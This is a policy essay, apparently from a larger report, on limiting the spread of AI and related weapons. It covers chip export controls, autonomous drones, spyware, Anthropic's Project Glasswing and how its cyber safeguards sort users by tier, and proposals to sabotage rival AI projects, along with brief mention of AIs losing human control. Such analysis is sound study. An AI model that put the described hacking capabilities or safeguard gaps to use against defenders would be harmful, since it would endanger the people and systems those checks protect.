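Critics of chip controls say the controls push China to learn to do without American chips. The longest test of that argument is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on common lists in Paris, and any member could block an exception. Kennedy complained that allies always wanted to dilute these lists.

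The controls didn't lead to a strong Soviet computer industry. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of relying on their own designs. The copies could run Western software, but IBM had newer machines by the time Soviet factories produced them in quantity, and the gap remained. CoCom's controls were only part of the reason, because central planning and the lack of competing firms would have held Soviet computing back anyway.

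Companies also evaded CoCom's export controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian firm supplied the computer controls for them. The export papers described a simpler machine. CoCom found out only when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to it in late 1985, which supports CNAS's case for rewarding informants. American export controls also cost the country's economy about $9 billion in 1985, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987.

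China is a much more capable opponent for such a system. It has a huge commercial market for computers, many competing companies, and engineers who have worked all over the world. Controls give these companies a guaranteed customer. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) quotes a letter in which the chairman of the House China committee wrote that DeepSeek had got cutting-edge results from the H800, a reduced-performance chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This supports the critics only in part, because Nvidia's engineers helped and the chip was still American. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips.

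Both sides may be right over different periods. In an invented example, China without controls would import a million advanced chips a year and make 200,000 itself, with its own output growing by 20% a year. Controls cut imports to 140,000 smuggled chips a year but make domestic output grow faster. The table gives China's total supply each year, in millions of chips.

| Year | No controls | Controls, output grows 30% a year | Controls, output grows 50% a year |
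|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 7.83 |

Controls have backfired by year 5 in the last column, but they work until about year 9 in the column before it. In either case, someone who expects the next three years to decide who leads in AI should favour controls. If the competition is expected to last decades, the case for controls depends on how fast Chinese factories can grow, which depends largely on whether they can buy the machines.

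That makes the MATCH Act the most important of the three bills for this argument. McGuire says it would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print the patterns on advanced chips. According to Faisal, it gives allied governments 150 days to align their own controls, and negotiators have already softened its limits on servicing machines China owns. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has the same reason to weaken the list that Kennedy's allies had.

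## AI-enabled drones and hacking tools

The American chip rules cover processors for data centres. A drone that recognises tanks by itself needs a much weaker computer, which shops sell to students and hobbyists for a few hundred dollars. A hacking tool is even easier to move across a border because it is only software. Both are already spreading, so governments have to plan to defend against them as well as restrict access to them.

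### Drones that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon is commonly defined as one that, once switched on, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Most attack drones still have a pilot who steers by video. Jamming can break the radio link, so manufacturers add software that lets the drone finish the attack alone.

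The camera, motors and processor in such a drone also work in one that inspects crops or follows a cyclist, so a supplier can't tell from an order for small computers which kind of drone the buyer is making. A software update may turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one without changing any part that a customs officer could see.

In The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?*, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn considers how an inspector might tell whether a weapon is autonomous. A specialised AI chip is a clue, but it may only help a human operator aim. An armed drone with no radio receiver is probably autonomous. If export rules become stricter whenever a weapon contains AI, officials will often have to make this judgement and will sometimes get it wrong.

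Kallenborn therefore wants governments to sort autonomous weapons by risk before choosing controls. He asks whether a thief could separate the AI from the weapon, how reliable the weapon is, and how much it could upset a military balance.

| Weapon | Main concern | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that seeks out enemy radars | Fairly low risk | Ordinary arms export rules |
| Large AI-piloted fighter | Theft of the software, if it can run elsewhere | Ordinary rules, plus protection against hackers |
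| Small autonomous attack drone | Smuggling, and autonomy that inspectors can't see | Police work and technical checks |
| Very large swarm for killing people | Casualties on the scale of WMD | Binding limits, including on the United States |
| Autonomous nuclear weapon | Catastrophe after an error | Binding limits, including on the United States |

He would even help some countries get more reliable autonomous weapons, and he opposes a complete ban. This approach makes sense for weapons that governments sell to one another. It is less useful against a militia that buys civilian drones and downloads the software, because nobody applies for a licence.

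### Nvidia processors in Russian drones

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate described the parts of a captured V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and select targets by itself. The drone's computer was a Chinese board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. Nvidia, which makes the Jetson series for robots and smart cameras, stopped selling to Russia in 2022. Investigators had already found an older Jetson in Russia's Lancet drones.

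Arrests have closed some supply routes. In 2023 American prosecutors charged three people with sending about $7 million worth of electronics to Russia from companies in Brooklyn. Ukrainian forces had found some of the same components in captured equipment, including Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones. Two of the three, Nikolay Goltsev and Kristina Puzyreva, received prison sentences of 40 and 24 months. Russian buyers could still order similar parts through traders in China, Turkey and elsewhere.

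Sanctions raised the price Russia pays for export-controlled goods. A Bank of Finland study found that Chinese exporters charged Russia 87% more for these goods in 2024 than in 2021, while they charged other countries 9% more. But electronics are a small part of the cost of a large drone. If a $35,000 drone contains $500 worth of restricted parts, an 87% increase adds $435, or a little over 1% of the drone's cost.

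CSIS counted about 200 launches a week of Russia's Shahed-type drones in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. The controls failed to make electronics scarce enough to stop this fivefold increase, though Russia might have built even more drones, or better ones, without sanctions.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries. They agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Support has grown for a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and restrict the rest.

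Much of the remaining dispute is about definitions. According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Most other governments thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that making identification a separate condition could exclude too many weapons. Governments also disagree about whether existing law requires human control and judgement. Austria and Pakistan think it does, while the United States considers control and judgement useful ways of complying with the law.

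In November 2026 Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the convention's review conference to start negotiating rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text overnight. At about 2 a.m. the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and by 3.30 delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The conference agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

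Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia, but his account of the last few hours is mostly about Russia. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted much more and set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

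Countries that want a treaty could now go to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster bombs. Either way, they would probably have to proceed without the main producers. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026 signed its declaration. Volpi Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that refused.

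A treaty of this kind would also mainly cover how armies use autonomous weapons. It might make some governments more careful about exports, but it wouldn't stop shops from selling Jetson boards.

### Spyware companies and their weak points

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Governments have bought spyware to monitor terrorists and criminals, and also journalists and political opponents.

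A spyware company is easier to pressure than a smuggler in China. It has investors, bank accounts and staff who travel, and its customers need constant support because Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws that let the spyware in. The United States put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021. In February 2024 it announced visa bans for people involved in the misuse of spyware, and a month later it froze the property of people and companies behind Intellexa, which sells the rival spyware Predator.

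Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial hacking tools, in February 2024. The talks led to a voluntary code of practice in April 2025. More than 20 governments, not including Israel, endorsed the code and agreed to control exports, supervise their own use of these tools and penalise irresponsible sellers.

These measures hurt NSO, which lost business and ran into serious financial trouble, but they did not end the trade. Researchers at Google and Amnesty International reported in December 2025 that customers were still using Predator. Later that month the US Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list. Governments regulate spyware half-heartedly, in part because many want to buy it.

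AI models that find and exploit software flaws are harder to control in this way. They are general programming tools, so there is no separate spyware industry to blacklist, and a user who has downloaded an open-weight model needs no further help from its developer. But while the best model is still closed, its developer can decide who uses it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

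Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the British AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that it had still not developed adequate safeguards. A week later it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Either Anthropic had improved its safeguards very quickly or it had accepted weaker ones than its earlier statement implied were needed.

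The head start over attackers lasted about five months, until an open-weight model outside Anthropic's control built complete attacks by itself. This happened earlier than Anthropic had forecast, although its forecast was about many companies, not just one.

Anthropic has since replaced the simple list of partners with something closer to export licensing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three levels of access, one each for defensive work, authorised test attacks and testing safety systems. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users with defensive access. They blocked none for users cleared for test attacks, and the model completed 34 tasks for those users. The safeguards clearly distinguish between users, but the test didn't measure how well Anthropic can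 spot an attacker with a convincing application.

### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Anthropic says Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026. Outsiders can't check how many of these the partners repaired, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it. Outsiders can track only the flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

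| Open-source flaws, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376, of which 94.2% were real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, by Anthropic's broader count | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lowest of these figures and calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in the argument. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared its numbers with Anthropic's and found that 217 leaves out fixes by maintainers who never updated Anthropic on the flaw's status. The larger figure of 629 is fairer but is still only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported.

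The rate of repair is also low. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives 421 repairs by the broader count in early September. That makes 208 more in eight weeks, or 26 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need

(5,087 − 629) / 26 ≈ 171 weeks

or more than three years, to deal with the remaining reports. Many of the reports were recent, so the pace may improve. It may also get worse, because Anthropic has started sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who ask for them.

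Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 of the 25 were not security flaws and the other six were of low severity. Results from one well-tested program are weak evidence about others, but each false report takes time that someone could have spent on a repair.

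Organisations with paid engineers who could repair their own software made much better use of the head start. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 in October and attributed the volume to AI (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Much of the open-source work, however, was still to be done when the head start ended.

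In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them at first, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But the usual delay before publication is 90 days, so that reason is much weaker for flaws found in April. Anthropic could also have published how many flaws its partners had repaired, without identifying the flaws.

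### Removing attack material from Kimi

Moonshot tried a different control with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model it released in October 2026. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would have less dangerous knowledge that users could extract. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous Kimi model's 33%.

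Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A model that can write and debug complicated programs can apparently work out much of hacking from those skills alone.

The measure still helps, since the failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and more errors make an attack that needs many correct steps less likely to succeed. Unlike a filter on a company's website, it also stays in place when someone downloads the model. But a determined user can train the model further on the missing material, and defenders lose the same skills as attackers.

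### Defence after the weapon has spread

Patches (software repairs) and counter-drone systems are newer forms of what Aspin called protection. The Pentagon provided protection for soldiers, but hospitals, power companies and airports have to provide much of their own.

The Pentagon's two best-known protections in the 1990s were protective suits and the anthrax vaccine. A suit helps against many chemical and biological agents, but it is hot, slows people down and has to be at hand when an attack comes. The vaccine, which the Pentagon began giving to troops in 1998, protected against one disease and originally took six doses over 18 months. Shortages then forced the Pentagon to cut the programme back.

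| Defence | What it stops | When it has to be ready | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective suit | Many chemical and biological agents | Within minutes of a warning | Keep troops in suits until they tire |
| Anthrax vaccine | One disease | Months before | Use another agent |
| Patch | One software flaw | Before an attack on that flaw | Find another flaw |
| Jammer | Drones that need a radio link | On site | Make the drone autonomous |
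| Interceptor | Most small drones | On site, in large numbers | Send more drones |

Patches resemble vaccines, but they differ in two ways. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, so one engineer's work can protect millions of machines. Publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), the cyber research lead at the security firm Dream said that one attacker had built a working attack nine hours after a flaw became public.

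Most users patch serious software flaws long after attackers start exploiting them. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that attackers took an average of three days to exploit serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026. The median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit was 87 days, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*.

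These delays limit what a head start can achieve. Suppose it lasts 150 days, and a flaw takes 30 days to check and report and 14 days to repair, which is Anthropic's average for serious ones. If half of users then take more than 87 days to install the patch, the whole process takes

30 + 14 + 87 = 131 days

Only flaws found in the first 19 days will be fixed for at least half of users before attackers get a similar model. If the installation time fell to 14 days, the same would be true of flaws found up to day 92. Faster installation would therefore help more than a better model for finding flaws.

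General precautions are closer to protective suits, because they help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Examples include requiring a second proof of identity at login and separating a hospital's office computers from its medical equipment. These measures are old, and an organisation can take them before any dangerous model exists.

Counter-drone defences also work best in layers. If jamming stops 60% of 100 drones and interceptors stop 75% of the rest, 10 get through:

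100 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 10

If the drones become autonomous and jamming no longer works, 25 get through, assuming there are enough interceptors. An airport with only jammers would then have no defence. Interceptors also have to be cheap, because an attacker can exhaust a stock of million-dollar missiles with drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

### Signs of a wasted head start

The clearest sign would be attackers exploiting flaws that defenders had found months earlier. There is little evidence of this so far. VulnCheck has found that attackers exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%, compared with about 1.4% of all flaws recorded in 2026. This offers limited reassurance because developers usually wait until they have a patch before publishing a flaw, so the figures exclude the thousands of unrepaired flaws that are still secret. No one can say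 how many of those flaws attackers have found for themselves.

A second sign is finished patches that nobody has installed, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the exploited flaws detected on their systems, and that repairs were taking longer than before (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Most of those flaws were unrelated to Glasswing, but the same overworked departments have to install its patches.

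Attackers have not fully used the delay yet. The security company Rapid7 found AI use in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, although investigators can't always tell when a hacker has used it. Defenders may therefore have longer than the five months. To use that time, they would need to pay open-source maintainers and help small hospitals and utilities install patches. A government could judge the effort by counting each month how many exposed machines still have a known flaw.

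## Sabotage and strikes against another state's AI project

Export controls can slow a rival state's AI project, and patches can limit the harm its models do, but neither would stop the project. Governments have sabotaged and bombed nuclear programmes, and under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) they would threaten to do the same to a rival's bid for AI dominance.

### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose

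*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because it would be threatened whether or not the rival kept control of the AI. A rival that kept control might use the AI to find every enemy submarine or to build a missile defence that worked, and nuclear deterrence would then no longer restrain it. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger.

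The route that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, the developer would do a decade's work in a year.

Some critics doubt that anyone would get so far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025) that China was only about six months behind the United States at the time and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so governments would have to act on a forecast.

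The proposed responses form a ladder, so that a government can start with something mild and give its rival a chance to back down.

| Step | Example | Would the target notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on the developer's staff and communications | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run, or stealing the weights | Perhaps not for some time |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power supply | Yes |
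| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening things unrelated to AI | Yes |

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also propose several measures to keep a dispute from turning into a war:

- Governments would tell one another in advance which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go.
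- They would improve their means of cyberattack, so that they had an alternative to missiles.
- Developers would build large data centres far from cities.
- Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. An AI program might do the inspecting and report only whether the site was complying, which would protect the owner's secrets.
- States would agree not to bury or fortify their data centres. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

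A government would struggle to win domestic support for the last of these, because it would have to deliberately leave its most valuable project open to attack.

### Denial and punishment

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD, under which a nuclear attack would bring a devastating attack in return. The resemblance is fairly loose, because MAD relies on what deterrence theorists call deterrence by punishment, while MAIM relies on deterrence by denial, the threat to make the project fail before it is finished.

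Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it "preemption", but most such attacks would be preventive strikes on unfinished projects, which are harder to justify legally. They argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence, but concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence that way.

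A larger weakness in the comparison with Iran is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them, whereas the most likely targets of MAIM, the United States and China, have hundreds or thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China did not yet have a bomb.

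The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an international ban on frontier AI development, enforced by air strikes on data centres that broke it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), however, concludes that MAIM would probably not work as proposed. The essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The target must stand to lose more than it could gain, and its leaders must care about such losses.

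### Where to draw the line

AI development has no event as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a developer advances by steps too small to justify a response. MIRI adds that progress towards automated research is gradual, that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and that a model can become considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the project.

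Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AIs without people would be a clear enough line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Laws also influence behaviour despite containing vague words such as "reasonable".

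A threat can be vague and still work, but the examples of blackouts and the legal term "reasonable" are easier cases than AI. A blackout is a visible event that happens on a particular day, and a rival may have other reasons for not causing one. Courts decide what "reasonable" means, but no court could settle whether a Chinese laboratory's research was 70% or 100% automated.

### Seeing inside a rival's project

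A government also has to know when its rival crosses the line. Satellites can find a very large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. The proposal relies on inspections to fill this gap, and on the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet detect.

Espionage could partly solve the problem of observing a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax" and expect capable states to get in. They add that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the danger comes only from proposing deterrence, but it doesn't give a government the information it needs to choose a target. In 2002 American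 analysts had strong reasons to study Iraq closely and still got its weapons programmes wrong.

Better security would make the problem worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world much like MAIM, and notes that it needs laboratories secure enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. A developer would find that level hard to aim for. If it follows RAND's advice on protecting weights from the most capable states, it also removes the visibility that MAIM depends on.

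### Buried and dispersed computing

Wildeford and Delaney think a developer could put a project out of reach of attack by training a model across many smaller sites or by hiding a large one. MAIM's supporters reply that today's best models need so many chips, and the chips give off so much heat, that hiding them is impractical. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary one takes 18 months, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. Rivals could sabotage the underground site during construction, and the developer would struggle to expand it later.

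This argument is persuasive for the next few years, but it weakens if the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A state could then do in a small bunker what now requires a site visible from space.

A state may have an ordinary reason to fortify its AI project. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is considering underground data centres because Iranian drones damaged the ones above ground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, would treat a state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate as having confirmed its hostile intentions.

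### The Amazon data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel started their second war on Iran, drone strikes damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports AWS's statement that drones "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and that a strike nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

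Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The semi-official Fars news agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the site in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but nobody has said publicly whether the strikes interrupted it.

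AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from putting out fires. On 15 September, more than six months after the attack, it said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three "availability zones" (groups of data centres meant to fail independently) in the Emirates. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones at once, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand. The company was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

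According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. This supports both sides of the argument about MAIM. An attacker didn't need bombs like those the United States dropped on Fordow to close a data centre for half a year. But the strikes permanently destroyed only data that nobody had copied elsewhere, and an AI developer would certainly keep copies of its weights.

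The comparison with an AI project is imperfect, because a bank can move to another data centre much more easily than a developer can replace hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Losing its largest site might delay a frontier developer's next model by many months. The developer could still run its existing models elsewhere, and could resume training from the last saved copy once it had the chips.

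### Delay without denial

Copies also limit what covert sabotage can do. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so MIRI expects them to notice interference and go back to a version saved before it began. They would then lose the work done since that version, plus the time needed to find and repair the fault.

Suppose a project needs 12 months, and a rival manages one successful attack every three months, each costing the developer a month of work. The developer makes two months' progress in every three, so the project takes

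12 / (2/3) = 18 months

Attacks would stop the project altogether only if each one delayed it by at least as long as the attacker needs to mount the next. In MIRI's tabletop exercises, where people play the American and Chinese governments, players often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but the essay's author had not seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, stop AI development. The author admits that the sample is small.

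A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Let V be what a state thinks it would gain by winning, C the cost of its project, and K any further punishment that accompanies successful sabotage. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, and the state would otherwise win, trying is a bad bet only when

p > (V − C) / (V + K)

If winning is worth 20 times the cost of the project and there is no further punishment, sabotage has to succeed 95% of the time to deter the project. If the punishment is as large as the value of winning, 48% is enough. Fear of a rival's victory makes winning seem more valuable, and if it raises that value to 30 times the cost while the punishment stays the same, the threshold rises to 58%.

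MIRI's main worry about the threat is that sabotage alone is unlikely to be reliable enough, so a government would have to add punishment, for instance by threatening things unrelated to AI. MIRI also acknowledges that leaders who dislike risk might give up at much lower odds than such a calculation suggests.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from a RAND group led by Iskander Rehman, which argues that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. They answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the state continues. The developer would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose a less dangerous method if rivals had said they would sabotage a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja want to hold back superintelligence for "some years", until states can agree on something more stable. By that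 standard, a series of delays could count as a success if governments used the time to negotiate.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think China might risk American dominance, which is uncertain, rather than start a war by attacking an American data centre. Washington could also promise massive retaliation for any sabotage and fortify its laboratories. Deterrence would then protect the AI project instead of preventing it.

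Iran's attacks on the AWS sites are little help in judging this risk. American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing Iran, so it had much less to lose by attacking than China would in peacetime.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that the danger comes from the race itself. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. Agreed steps short of war would at least give it an alternative. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also lists preventive war among the dangers of a race to build AI that matches the best human experts in every field.

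But a government with more options on the escalation ladder may also be more tempted to attack. Covert sabotage looks low-risk and deniable, and a government that would never order a missile strike might approve it. If the targeted developer then had an accidental failure at a tense moment, its government might blame the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without faults, which gives a saboteur cover but also makes false accusations more likely.

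### Is there time to act?

The threat works only if

detection + decision + action < time from the red line to a finished system

Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take days or weeks. Suppose a rival needs 60 days to detect a recursion, 14 days to decide on a response it has prepared in advance, and 30 days to carry it out, for a total of 104 days. The last row of the table replaces the 14 days with the 15 months that the IAEA's board took to refer Iran to the Security Council, which raises the total to 544 days.

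| | Recursion takes two weeks | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 14 days | 180 days | 730 days |
| Margin with a prepared response | −90 days | 76 days | 626 days |
| Margin with 15 months of deliberation | −530 days | −364 days | 186 days |

The IAEA's board is a slow example because, by the Western account, it deliberately postponed the referral. Israel started bombing the day after the board's original finding, though it had been preparing for years. In Syria, about five months passed between the photographs from inside Al Kibar and the air strike. States acting alone can therefore decide much faster than international bodies, but they give up the legitimacy of an international decision.

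AI also improves while officials deliberate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over m months they therefore grow by a factor of

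2^(m / 3.6)

| Delay | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 5 months, as with Al Kibar | 2.6-fold |
| 15 months, as with the Iran referral | 18-fold |

The best public models now reach 27 hours of human work on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued for 15 months, they would reach about 485 hours, or twelve working weeks. A government that deliberated for those 15 months would begin when models could do a few days' work and finish when they could do three months' work, so its judgement about what is dangerous can go out of date before it decides. METR tests mostly software tasks and the trend could change, so these figures don't show how close anyone is to superintelligence.

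### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI would move the red line back to steps that take longer and are easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. If a large data centre takes 18 months to build and rivals can object when construction starts, they gain about 540 days. Even if recursion then took only two weeks, rivals would have 450 days to spare with a prepared response, or 10 days if they deliberated for 15 months.

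Drawing the line earlier would make the threat much broader. Most large data centres serve ordinary customers, and a rule that made all large data centres possible targets would remove the distinction that Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted inspectors to draw. MIRI accepts that an earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, compare the threat of sabotage with three other policies. Under an "Off Switch and Halt", countries together build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. In a "US National Project", the American government races for dominance, and "Light-Touch" leaves private developers mostly alone.

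| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they already favoured a halt. They rate the threat of sabotage as safer overall than an American race for dominance and no more likely to cause a war.

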